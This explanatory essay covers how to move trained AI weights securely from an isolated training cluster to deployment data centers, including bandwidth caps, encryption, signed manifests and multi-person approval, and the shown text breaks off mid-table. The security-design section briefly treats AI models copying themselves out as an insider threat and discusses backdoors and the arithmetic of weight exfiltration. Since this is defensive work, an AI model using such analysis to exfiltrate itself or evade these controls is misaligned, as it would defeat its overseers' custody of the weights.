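# Moving trained AI weights from an isolated training cluster to deployment data centers

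## Weights, isolated clusters and security levels

Moving the weights of a trained AI model from an isolated training cluster to the data centers that serve its users is an information security problem. A developer that fears theft by a foreign state can train its strongest model on machines with no connection to any outside network. But customers reach the model over the internet, and the machines that answer them need its weights. The developer must therefore either move a copy of the weights out through the barrier around the training cluster or serve customers from beside the cluster, through a much narrower opening in that barrier.

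### What a thief gets

A trained large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and whatever the model has learned is stored in them. The weights of a frontier model, one at least as capable as the best of its time, take up terabytes of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). This report by RAND, an American research organization, gave the field much of its vocabulary.

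RAND argues for protecting the weights first because they save a thief so much work. A rival starting from nothing needs the training data, the algorithms and a great deal of computing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A rival who has the weights needs only the architecture, meaning the order and layout of the operations that use the weights, and computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is also secret, but many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights, so for practical purposes a thief who has the weights needs nothing more from the developer.

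The developer also loses control over how people use the model. A thief can remove the safety training that the developer added before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and model weights. Misuse of the developer's own service is a milder problem. In April 2026, a group of unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor, according to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* (June 2026). A developer can close such an account, but it cannot recall a copied file. RAND has already counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day was permanently leaked.

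Weights are easier to defend because the files are so large. Nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and smuggling them out over a network unnoticed is hard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes weights as uniquely defensible for this reason. Algorithmic ideas are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that some can escape in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. A physical barrier therefore suits weights unusually well, but a developer loses part of that advantage if it builds a regular route for sending terabytes out.

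### Training and serving

Training changes the weights, while serving, also called inference, only reads them. When a user's request arrives, the chips combine it with the weights through a long series of multiplications and return text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in a paper on confidential inference that this computation requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. A developer therefore has to send the actual weights to any distant data center that will serve the model. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but the chips have to work on the unencrypted numbers during inference.

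A training run can continue for months in isolation, provided that someone brings in data and code, but commercial serving needs a constant connection. RAND treated this need as a basic constraint on how isolated a commercial model can be.

During a training run, the system saves its state at intervals in files called checkpoints. The developer prepares the serving weights, the version used to answer users, from a checkpoint. An export is one approved transfer of serving weights out of the training cluster.

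### Security domains and data diodes

Exporting weights moves them from one security domain to another. A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy and one responsible authority. The training cluster is one domain, and a deployment data center is usually another, with its own staff and software, quite possibly in a building owned by another company. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its catalogue of security controls that a transfer between domains with different policies may violate one of those policies. It therefore calls for the owner of the information to set rules at designated crossing points. The owner may forbid transfers, allow them in only one direction and enforce that in hardware, or provide a trustworthy way to relabel information so that it can be transferred.

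*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on that catalogue to set requirements for AI developers. Some of its domains are very small. For example, it treats an AI accelerator, the chip that does the multiplications, as a separate domain from its host computer, so that an intruder who controls the host still cannot read the chip's memory. Weights that arrive safely at the right building may therefore still have to cross the boundary between host and accelerator.

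The strictest one-way crossing is a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. It usually consists of an optical fiber running from a transmitter on one side to a receiver on the other, with no hardware that could send light back. Unlike a firewall, a diode does not rely on rules that an intruder who took over the device could rewrite. Because the receiver cannot acknowledge data or ask for missing pieces to be resent, the sender has to add redundancy or repeat the transmission.

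A diode that only lets data in suits a training cluster well. Training data, code and software updates can enter, but nothing can leave through the device, even if an attacker controls every machine inside. The diode doesn't protect against harmful inputs such as poisoned data, which is one reason Thiergart and colleagues want all external data to wait in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening.

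Exporting weights means sending data in the direction the diode blocks, so the developer needs a second, outbound path. Putting an outward-facing diode on that path would stop attackers from entering through it, but a thief already inside could still use it to send out stolen weights.

Diodes can still help where little traffic leaves. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for purpose-built serving facilities that combines diodes with strict partitioning and mathematically verified protocols. RAND holds that proven technology is enough to build these facilities now, but they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Its recommended uses are national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and do not include ordinary commercial service.

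### RAND's five levels

How much of this protection a developer needs depends on which attackers it expects to face. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class as the protection needed to stop it.

| Level | Operations the system should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
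| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, on the few targets that matter most to them |

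Each security level adds to the measures of the one below it. At SL2, the developer stops sending weights over public or unencrypted channels and keeps its encryption keys in a management system. At SL3, it gathers copies of the weights into centrally managed storage and lets staff access them only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds isolated storage and a hardware limit on how fast data can leave.

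The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while an SL5 system, in the definition that *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes, need only be one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations in question. RAND had reason to be careful, because public evidence is thinnest for SL5, the level that matters most for an isolated cluster. RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked them how feasible each of 38 ways to steal weights was for each class of attacker. The experts largely agreed about the three weaker classes but much less about the two strongest, and many of those with a national security background said that most of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

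Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker more specifically, as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art. The operation spends years on the job with a budget of up to $1 billion, and can draw on state infrastructure and on access that its institution has built up over decades. RAND observes that states develop their tools once and use them many times, so one more attack costs far less than building the capability from scratch. The $1 billion should therefore not be read as the price of one break-in. Such an attacker can also try several routes at once and wait for the weakest to fail.

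### The SL5 network

Thiergart and colleagues propose a layout with two nested parts to defend against this attacker. The outer part, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any external network. It may cover several sites, including remote offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's product does not expose the data. Every machine on the network stands in a "Red Zone", a space built to the rules US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for their most sensitive material. These rules require continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and shielding against stray radio signals. They forbid wireless devices, and also windows unless a safety code requires them.

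This network contains the Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks for every system that touches protected weights directly. Training, fine-tuning, inference and the study of a model's inner workings all happen there. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers, and AI models that run their own experiments, work in the wider SL5 Network and send requests across the enclave's boundary.

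Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Hardware limits the outbound data rate so that stealing the weights would take impractically long, and any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker even with several encryption devices in a row.

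This layout does not let the public use the model. Thiergart and colleagues say the network is for development, training and internal deployment. They forbid external connections and state that the network contains no publicly accessible components. The main user they have in mind is a developer close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its strongest model internally than from selling access to it. A year earlier, Thiergart had listed as an unsolved problem whether inference could continue at all under SL5. A second enclave at another site would give the developer's staff more computing power, but outside users could not reach it either. A company that wants to sell access to a model it has protected this way must depart from the layout, either by sending the weights to a less isolated place or by opening a channel for questions and answers, which the draft does not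 allow.

### A target for 2028 or 2029

None of this describes current practice. The SL5 Standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. It was released in March 2026 and posted to the preprint server arXiv in May. The SL5 Task Force last updated the web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), on June 4 without changing the version number. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they want to, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so.

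The SL5 Task Force acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and thinks automated AI research will likely arrive before they reach it. Estimates of where the companies stand come from informed observers, not from audits. In May 2025, Thiergart placed most of them between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3, with some measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for example, limits the bandwidth of outgoing traffic, but it enforces the limit at the network level, whereas SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware.

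Even if a developer built the isolated cluster, the cluster's defenses would not protect weights exported from it. One of the 38 routes on RAND's list is the existence of additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, which RAND classes as a way of bypassing the main security system altogether. An export deliberately creates such a copy unless the weights stay equally protected outside the cluster. An attacker with $1 billion and years to work will not attack the cluster if the same weights are easier to steal from a courier, a key server or a rented data hall in another state. Can the developer export the weights without making the export the easiest way to steal them?

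## What must leave the cluster and why it exceeds the outbound limit

How hard an export is to protect depends partly on its size. Most of what a training run saves can stay in the cluster, but the rest is still far too large for the narrow outbound channel that the SL5 draft allows.

### Checkpoints and serving weights

A checkpoint is much bigger than the model inside it because it also stores values used by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts each weight after a batch of training data. The best-known optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent corrections to that weight and one of their squares. Large models also usually train in mixed precision, which means the chips multiply with 16-bit copies of the weights for speed while the optimizer updates a more exact 32-bit copy. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 14 bytes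 per weight, with 2 for the 16-bit copy, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 4 for each of the two averages.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion. At 14 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of a 2-trillion-parameter model takes 28 terabytes (TB). The weights alone take 4 TB at 16 bits per parameter, 2 TB at 8 bits and 1 TB at 4 bits.

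The 14-byte figure depends on the optimizer. Developers of open frontier models who have disclosed their recipes since 2025 have moved most of the training from Adam to a newer optimizer, Muon, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026). Muon keeps one running average where Adam keeps two, as *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) notes. If everything else stays the same, the checkpoint takes about 10 bytes per parameter, or 20 TB in total.

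A developer needs the optimizer's data to resume an interrupted run. *LLMTailor* (2026) explains that without it, training can restart with large spikes or noisy updates. A deployment data center only reads the weights, so it doesn't need this data. Exporting it would add 24 TB to the Adam example and help a thief continue training the model more smoothly.

### Converting the weights before export

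The weights must be converted before they can be served. During training, thousands of chips each hold a slice of the model and save it separately. A conversion program collects the slices, drops the optimizer data and splits the weights again to fit the software and the number of chips at the destination.

The developer then usually quantizes the weights, which means rounding them to fewer bits. A common method divides the weights into small groups and stores one scale factor for each group. In a 4-bit format, it then rounds each weight to one of 16 values. The scale factors also take up space, so the 4-bit file is slightly larger than 1 TB.

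Rounding this coarse does little damage to large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, tested three 4-bit versions of its 375-billion-parameter model on following instructions, school mathematics and short programming tasks. The average score barely fell, or rose slightly, when the activations (the intermediate results of the computation) kept 8 or 16 bits. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well lowered it by 0.74 points. The two smallest models in the family, with 3.7 billion and 0.9 billion parameters, lost 6.9 and 5.3 points in one 4-bit format. The large model already scored 90 or higher on all three tests before rounding, and none of the tests measures whether it still refuses dangerous requests, so a developer would want to repeat its safety tests on the rounded version.

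Four-bit weights are already normal for very large open models. NVIDIA lists a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that stores the model's "experts", blocks of weights of which only a few run for any given token, at 4 bits and everything else at 8. The dimensions published in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) imply that experts hold about 97 percent of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, so the file should be a little over 0.8 TB before scale factors. Moonshot AI applied 4-bit rounding while training Kimi K3, from the fine-tuning stage onward, so that the model could adapt to it. Kimi K3's weights should take about 1.4 TB.

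A developer that rounds the 16-bit weights before export can test the exact file that will leave the cluster. In principle, it could instead export the 16-bit weights and round them at the destination. The conversion software there would then have to handle a larger and more exact copy, and customers would use a model that differs from the one tested in the cluster.

The drawback is that the developer has to know the destination's hardware in advance. *K2-Horizon*'s developers accepted the loss from 4-bit activations because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do fast 4-bit multiplication only when weights and activations are both 4-bit. A developer that serves one model on two kinds of chip may need two files and therefore two exports.

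### When a small update is enough

If the destination already holds an earlier version of the model, the developer may be able to send only the changes. One way to do this is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, a common kind of adapter consists of two thin matrices, *m* × *r* and *r* × *n*, whose product the serving software adds to the original. The adapter has *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers instead of *mn*. A matrix inside one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts has 7,168 × 3,072 entries, about 22 million. With *r* = 16, its adapter would have about 164,000, less than 1 percent as many. Developers often adapt only some of the matrices, which shrinks the file further.

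The other way is a difference file, which lists how each weight has changed. Han and colleagues describe a system that applies the same idea to saving training runs. It stores frequent "differential" checkpoints between full ones, and to recover a run it must start from the last full checkpoint and apply every later difference in order. A difference file can be as large as the weights. If further training has changed every weight, an 8-bit difference file for the 2-trillion-parameter model has 2 trillion entries and takes 2 TB, the same as the 8-bit weights. The file is smaller if most weights are unchanged after rounding, or if the developer keeps only the largest changes, a form of compression that Han and colleagues also discuss. Dropping the small changes produces a slightly different model, so the developer should rebuild the model inside the cluster from the old version plus the update,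 and test the result.

Both methods work for a correction, a new skill or another round of fine-tuning on a model that is already deployed, but not for a newly trained base model or a changed architecture.

An update is worth much less to a thief than the full weights, because nobody can run it without the earlier version of the model. But the shapes of an adapter's matrices reveal the dimensions of the layers it modifies, and the pattern of changes may hint at what the developer trained. A thief who has already stolen the earlier version can add the update and get the new model with very little effort, so the developer has to protect updates as carefully as full weights if there is any chance that the earlier version has leaked. Someone who controls the serving software can also leave out a safety fix that is sent as a separate adapter.

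### The outbound limit

The hardware cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave is control SC-7(10) of the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to hold even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic reasoning: if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data center, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in.

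A cap on the rate gives a slightly different guarantee from a cap on the total. It sets a minimum time for the theft:

T = 8S/B

Here T is the time in seconds, S is the size of the stolen file in bytes, B is the cap in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. The 8-bit weights in the example contain 16 trillion bits. At a cap of 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), which is slower than most home internet connections, sending them would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

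| Copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model | Size | Time to leave at 1 Mbit/s | Rate needed to leave in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint (Adam) | 28 TB | 7.1 years | 62 Gbit/s |
| 16-bit weights | 4 TB | 370 days | 8.9 Gbit/s |
| 8-bit weights | 2 TB | 185 days | 4.4 Gbit/s |
| 4-bit weights | 1 TB | 93 days | 2.2 Gbit/s |

The 1 Mbit/s cap is only an illustration. Thiergart and colleagues say a developer should set the cap based on its model's size and the attackers it expects, and they list the actual threshold as an open question.

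The times in the table assume that the thief uses the whole channel day and night. The model's normal outputs would then stop arriving, and somebody would notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the channel would need about five years to send out the 8-bit weights.

On the other hand, a thief can shrink the file further, because a stolen copy can need days of repair, while a model on its way to customers has to stay fast to run. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a 1.5-billion-parameter model about sixteenfold with little loss after some retraining. At that ratio, the 4 TB of 16-bit weights would become 250 GB and could leave in 23 days. A 7-billion-parameter model in the same study lost much more accuracy, though it also got less retraining, and nobody has published such a test on a frontier model. Still, a developer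 that sets its cap by the size of its serving file, rather than the size of the smallest copy a thief would still want, is probably overestimating how long a theft would take.

All this also assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues state, that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. If they are not, the draft calls for other controls. Greenblatt's 2024 post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, popularized the idea of upload limits. It argued that a developer's best model probably does not generate many more tokens over its lifetime than it has parameters. Greenblatt gave the approach about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing attackers to break into the building, but was less hopeful in a later comment because developers had begun to favor smaller models. At least one developer has since reversed that trend. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has almost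 three times as many parameters as its 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 of 2025.

Whether the assumption holds also depends on what the model produces. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who reads ten pages of model-written text a day receives 240,000 bits, while one who also receives images, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video receives about 9.2 billion. If demand were perfectly even, a 1 Mbit/s channel could serve 360,000 of the first kind of user or nine of the second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, or keeping systems that exchange a lot of data inside the enclave.

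### Why a faster link for exports would remove the guarantee

The cap is there to stop the weights from leaving, so it also blocks an export. Moving the 8-bit weights in one hour requires 4.4 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), more than 4,000 times the cap in the example. Sending the 4-bit version halves the required rate, and allowing a day for the 8-bit version lowers it to 185 Mbit/s, still 185 times the cap. Only a small update fits, such as a 1 GB adapter, which would take a little over two hours. However, allowing such updates would mean that files of unreadable numbers regularly leave through a channel otherwise used for text, which makes a theft harder to spot.

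A data center can easily handle any of these speeds, so the cap could be raised for an hour at each export. But each second of that hour would let out as much data as 74 minutes of normal operation. An intruder who has waited inside the cluster for months would need only one such hour, or a way to make the device raise the cap when no export is due. The minimum time for a theft would fall from 185 days to the wait for the next export plus an hour.

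The developer could make this harder by using a physical switch that someone has to turn by hand, so that a remote attacker couldn't open the channel. But the person at the switch cannot see what goes through it. Encrypted files all look like random numbers, and an intruder could swap the approved file for a copy of the weights encrypted with the intruder's own key. To catch this, the developer would need a separate device that blocks any outgoing file that doesn't match the approved one. Such a device may be worth having, but it would protect the weights only if its checking logic had no exploitable flaw, whereas a fixed cap limits theft even when the theft goes undetected.

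A separate, faster link just for exports has the same problem all year round. B in the formula is the total rate at which data can leave across all routes. If a 1 Mbit/s channel and a 4.4 Gbit/s link both lead out of the enclave, a thief will use the faster link, and the cap on the slower channel no longer matters. Sending exports on encrypted physical media, as the SL5 draft requires, keeps the cap in place. But the cap does not protect the key to those media, since a 32-byte key would pass through the capped channel in a fraction of a millisecond.

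### How often a developer would export

The less often a developer needs to export weights, the more inconvenience it can tolerate in each export. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, offers a rough guide for 2026. The first DeepSeek-V4-Pro weights came out on April 23, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026). By August 27, NVIDIA had released *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026), a 4-bit conversion of a newer version. A new version about every four months would make roughly three a year. If DeepSeek also updated its smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at that pace and prepared each version of both models for two kinds of chip, it would need twelve exports a year.

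Moonshot AI's record is similar. By mid-November 2025, its page for *Kimi-K2* (2025) listed four sets of weights, including a base model that a company would not normally offer to customers. Published weights probably understate the number of exports, because a company that serves its own model can also correct it without announcing a new version. Three to a dozen full exports a year seems a reasonable guess for one developer, though the upper end is quite uncertain. Reinforcement learning spread over several sites would need new weights far more often.

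The release interval also helps show whether the cap is low enough. At 1 Mbit/s, a thief could copy the 4-bit weights in 93 days, before a developer on a four-month schedule had replaced them. Halving the cap would make the copying last beyond the next release, though this helps less if the new version differs only slightly from the old one and the pieces already stolen still work with it.

Even with twelve exports a year, a fast link would carry approved traffic for about 12 of the year's 8,760 hours and would be available to an intruder for the rest. A slower procedure would add a day or two of handling, which is a short delay for a model that gets a new version every four months.

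## Approving, encrypting and signing an export

A developer that sends weights out on physical media has to encrypt them first and make sure it has encrypted the right file. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption but give no procedure for preparing the package. A developer can build the procedure from standard cryptographic parts. The example is again the 4-bit version of a 2-trillion-parameter model, a file of about 1 TB.

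### Fixing the contents

The developer first copies the checkpoint it wants to release to read-only storage and computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file's contents. With a modern hash function such as SHA-384, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different 48-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one. Every later step refers to this hash instead of a file name, so nobody can test one model and then export another under the same name. Older hash functions do not give this assurance. RAND describes an operation, discovered in 2012, that exploited weaknesses in MD5 to forge a Microsoft-signed certificate.

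Next, the developer converts the checkpoint into serving weights. An intruder who controls the conversion program could add a backdoor (hidden behavior triggered by a secret phrase) or hide other data in the weights. Changing the last bit of a 16-bit weight barely affects the model, so a 16-bit file with 2 trillion weights could hide up to 250 GB, which is a quarter of the size of another 2-trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight. Four-bit files have much less room because each bit matters more, but even an export of a modest model could carry valuable secrets out of the cluster.

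The developer can guard against both by making the conversion reproducible, so that the same checkpoint and settings always produce exactly the same file. Two teams then run the conversion on separate machines and compare hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this method for the program that handles decrypted weights at the destination, where each party builds the program and they compare the results. The comparison exposes tampering on one machine, but not a flaw in software that both machines run or a backdoor already in the checkpoint. The developer runs its safety tests on the converted file and records that file's hash as the one to approve.

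### Encrypting the weights

The developer then splits the file into chunks, for example 1,000 chunks of 1 GB each. If one chunk arrives damaged, the sender can replace it without copying the whole terabyte again. Splitting is also necessary with AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, because it numbers the 16-byte blocks of a message with a 32-bit counter. This limits each message to about 69 GB (2³² × 16 bytes), so a 1 TB file needs at least 15 messages.

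AES-GCM is authenticated encryption, which means it both hides the data and makes changes detectable. It gives each chunk a 16-byte tag, which the destination recomputes when it decrypts the chunk. If anyone has changed even one bit, the tags do not match. Some encryption methods without tags let an attacker flip chosen bits of the data without being able to read it, which would be enough to damage a model. The tag can also cover an unencrypted label with the chunk's position, so that nobody can rearrange the chunks undetected.

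Each export gets its own data key, a random 256-bit number that the developer never reuses. AES-GCM needs a different starting value, called a nonce, for every chunk it encrypts under one key. If an operator encrypts two versions of a model under the same key and uses chunk numbers starting from 1 as the nonces both times, anyone with both ciphertexts can combine them to cancel out the encryption and see where the versions differ. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's safe usage limits, especially if a developer encrypts many models under one key. With a new key for each export, the chunk number can safely serve as the nonce.

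Using the chunk number as the nonce also guards against a compromised encryption machine, which could write the data key into nonces that were supposed to be random. A thousand 12-byte nonces could hold the 32-byte key 375 times over, and a thief who later copied the ciphertext would find the key stored beside it. The key itself must also be unpredictable. RAND cites reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) put a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. A developer can combine the outputs of two generators from different manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to compromise both.

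### Signing the manifest and wrapping the key

The tags do not prove who made the package, because anyone with the data key can produce valid tags. The developer therefore hashes the encrypted chunks, lists the hashes in a file called a manifest, and signs the manifest. Making a digital signature requires a private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The manifest for this export would be less than 100 kilobytes.

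| Entry in the signed manifest | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the frozen checkpoint and the converted weights | Substitution of an untested or altered model |
| Number, order, sizes and hashes of the encrypted chunks | Missing, swapped or additional data |
| Export number and expiry date | Reuse of an old package, such as a version with a known safety flaw |
| Name of the destination | Delivery of an approved package to another site |

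The destination can check the chunk hashes before it has the data key. After decryption, it hashes the weights and compares the result with the approved hash.

The developer then encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, which belongs to one named destination. This is called envelope encryption. With it, a developer can send the same ciphertext to three data centers, each with its own wrapped copy of the 32-byte data key. Encrypting the terabyte again would take only about 17 minutes per site at 1 GB per second, so a developer could also use a separate data key for each destination. The wrapping should also cover the manifest's hash, so that nobody can attach the key to a different package. The destination gets the data key only after its hardware has passed separate checks.

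Finally, the developer destroys the unencrypted files left by the conversion, along with its own copy of the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying unencrypted weights after preparing them for deployment, because they may be easier to steal than the encrypted ones. The frozen checkpoint stays in the cluster behind the outbound cap, but a copy forgotten on the machine that writes outgoing drives could leave on one of those drives. Overwriting files on a solid-state drive does not reliably erase them, because the drive may keep old data where the operating system cannot reach it. It is safer to encrypt the temporary storage from the start with a key that exists only in memory, and to erase that key at the end.

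### What the guard at the boundary can check

A transfer between security domains normally passes through a guard, a device that inspects data and blocks whatever breaks the rules. Encryption prevents this inspection, because tools that look for attacks or malicious code cannot detect them in encrypted data (STIG Viewer, *The operating system must prevent encrypted data from bypassing content checking mechanisms*, 2011).

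NIST's control AC-4(4) addresses this problem. SPARTA's *AC-4(4)*, which reproduces the control for space systems, lists four options: decrypt the data, block it, end the connection, or use another method that the organization defines. A guard that decrypted an export would need the data key and would hold the unencrypted weights at the edge of the cluster. Blocking the data or ending the connection would stop the export. The developer therefore has to use the last option, checking the contents before encryption and giving the guard proof of the check.

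The guard can check the manifest's signature, the chunks' hashes and total size, whether the destination is on its list, and whether it has already received that export number. It needs no secret keys, because public keys are enough to check signatures. An intruder who took over the guard could therefore let a bad package through but could not use the guard to decrypt a good one. For exports on physical media, the guard should be the only machine able to write to outgoing drives.

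An encrypted package can have a valid signature without containing the approved weights. A compromised encryption machine could encrypt a stronger, unapproved model, hash the result and submit it for signing. Before anyone signs, a second machine running different software should decrypt the package and check that the hash of its contents matches the approved hash. The second machine also needs the data key, which gives a thief another place to steal it from. This added risk seems worth accepting, because without the check one compromised machine could control what leaves the cluster.

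Inspecting the weights before encryption is also hard. NIST's discussion of the control, in STIG Viewer's *Flow Control of Encrypted Information*, extends the term "encryption" to encoded data that filters do not recognize. Unencrypted weights are a long list of numbers, and a filter cannot tell an approved model from a stolen one. It can check that the file contains only numbers in the expected layout, which is worth doing because some older model formats can run code when opened. Comparing two independent conversions is a much stronger test of the numbers themselves than scanning. Thiergart and colleagues do not cover this case, because their settings for inspecting transfers between domains deal only with harmful data coming in.

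### The key becomes the target

Once the ciphertext is outside the cluster, anyone with a copy needs only the 32-byte data key to obtain the weights. The key is too small for the outbound cap to delay it much. Sending the 4-bit weights out at 1 Mbit/s takes 93 days. To make the key take as long, the developer would have to lower the cap to one bit every 8.7 hours, and the cluster could then send out almost nothing.

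The key can also leak through side channels, which are unintended signals such as a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions. RAND reports that many people consider side channels too slow for stealing a full set of weights, but notes that they can carry a decryption key. A channel that leaked one bit per second would need about 250,000 years for the 4-bit weights and just over four minutes for the key. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. A person could also write the key down as 64 characters, or memorize it.

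Encryption therefore gives up the advantage of the weights' size. In return, the developer gets a secret small enough to keep in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. An HSM suits the wrapping key and the signing keys. The data key is more exposed, because the encryption machine needs it in memory while it encrypts the terabyte of weights. A thief needs the ciphertext as well as the key, so the developer shouldn't make the ciphertext freely available just because it is unreadable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may steal encrypted weights now and keep them until they can be decrypted.

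RAND's own benchmark for SL5 limits everything that leaves the isolated network to 50 GB a month. Weights are exempt if they are inside an HSM-like device, but encryption alone is not enough. The device would store the weights themselves and run the model, but could not output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing implementation of such a device. The encrypted media that Thiergart and colleagues allow are available today, but the safety of the weights then depends on the key.

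Backup copies of the data key would add to the danger. RAND is particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets a few people reach all the encryption keys in an emergency or for legal reasons. Its SL5 benchmark forbids any way of recovering a lost key. This rule causes very little trouble for an export, because a developer who loses the data key still has the frozen checkpoint and can make a new package.

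### Requiring several people to approve

Encryption does not protect the weights if one person can approve a false export or use the keys alone. Control AC-3(2) of the SL5 draft therefore requires dual authorization, in which two authorized people must approve a sensitive action. For operations on weights, at least one must be a custodian at SenL-5, the highest of the draft's five staff levels, which has the deepest vetting and closest monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because private companies have limited means of vetting their staff against sophisticated adversaries. They also count AI models that try to copy themselves out of the cluster as an insider threat. A model that helps to write or run the export software should therefore not be able to approve an export.

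From SL3 upward, RAND asks for more than two people to approve each new full copy of the weights, including an executive such as the chief information security officer. These approvers fix the number of copies in advance, and no more than 20 people may be able to make copies. At SL4, RAND also asks for at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that others can notice and block it. The same delay would suit exports, which a developer makes perhaps a dozen times a year.

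The SL5 draft allows two ways of enforcing dual authorization. One is a simple software workflow that counts approvals, but anyone who controls the software can bypass it, and RAND warns specifically about functions that let a user force a change through. The other is split knowledge, in which no single person has enough information to use the key. For approving exports, the developer can get a similar effect by giving each approver a separate signing key and configuring the guard to require several valid signatures.

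### Sharing a key among several holders

A set of separate signatures cannot replace some keys, such as a master key that protects all the wrapping keys. The developer can use *k*-of-*n* secret sharing to divide such a key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it.

The scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 works like drawing a line through points. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x*. The holders receive the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Two points determine the line, and the line crosses the vertical axis at the secret. One point fits infinitely many lines, so it does not determine the secret. For larger values of *k*, the developer uses a curve with more random coefficients:

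*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Here *s* is the secret. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, which ensures that *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about *s*. The key is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the machine they use then has the whole key. They should do this rarely, and on a machine used for nothing else.

How much safer is a key with several holders? Assume that an attacker has a probability *p* of gaining any particular holder, by bribery, hacking or other means, and that success with one holder does not affect the others. The probability of gaining at least *k* of *n* holders is:

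P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. The table shows the result for a 5 percent chance per holder, and how often too few holders would be available if each were absent 5 percent of the time.

| Rule | Attacker gains enough holders | Too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
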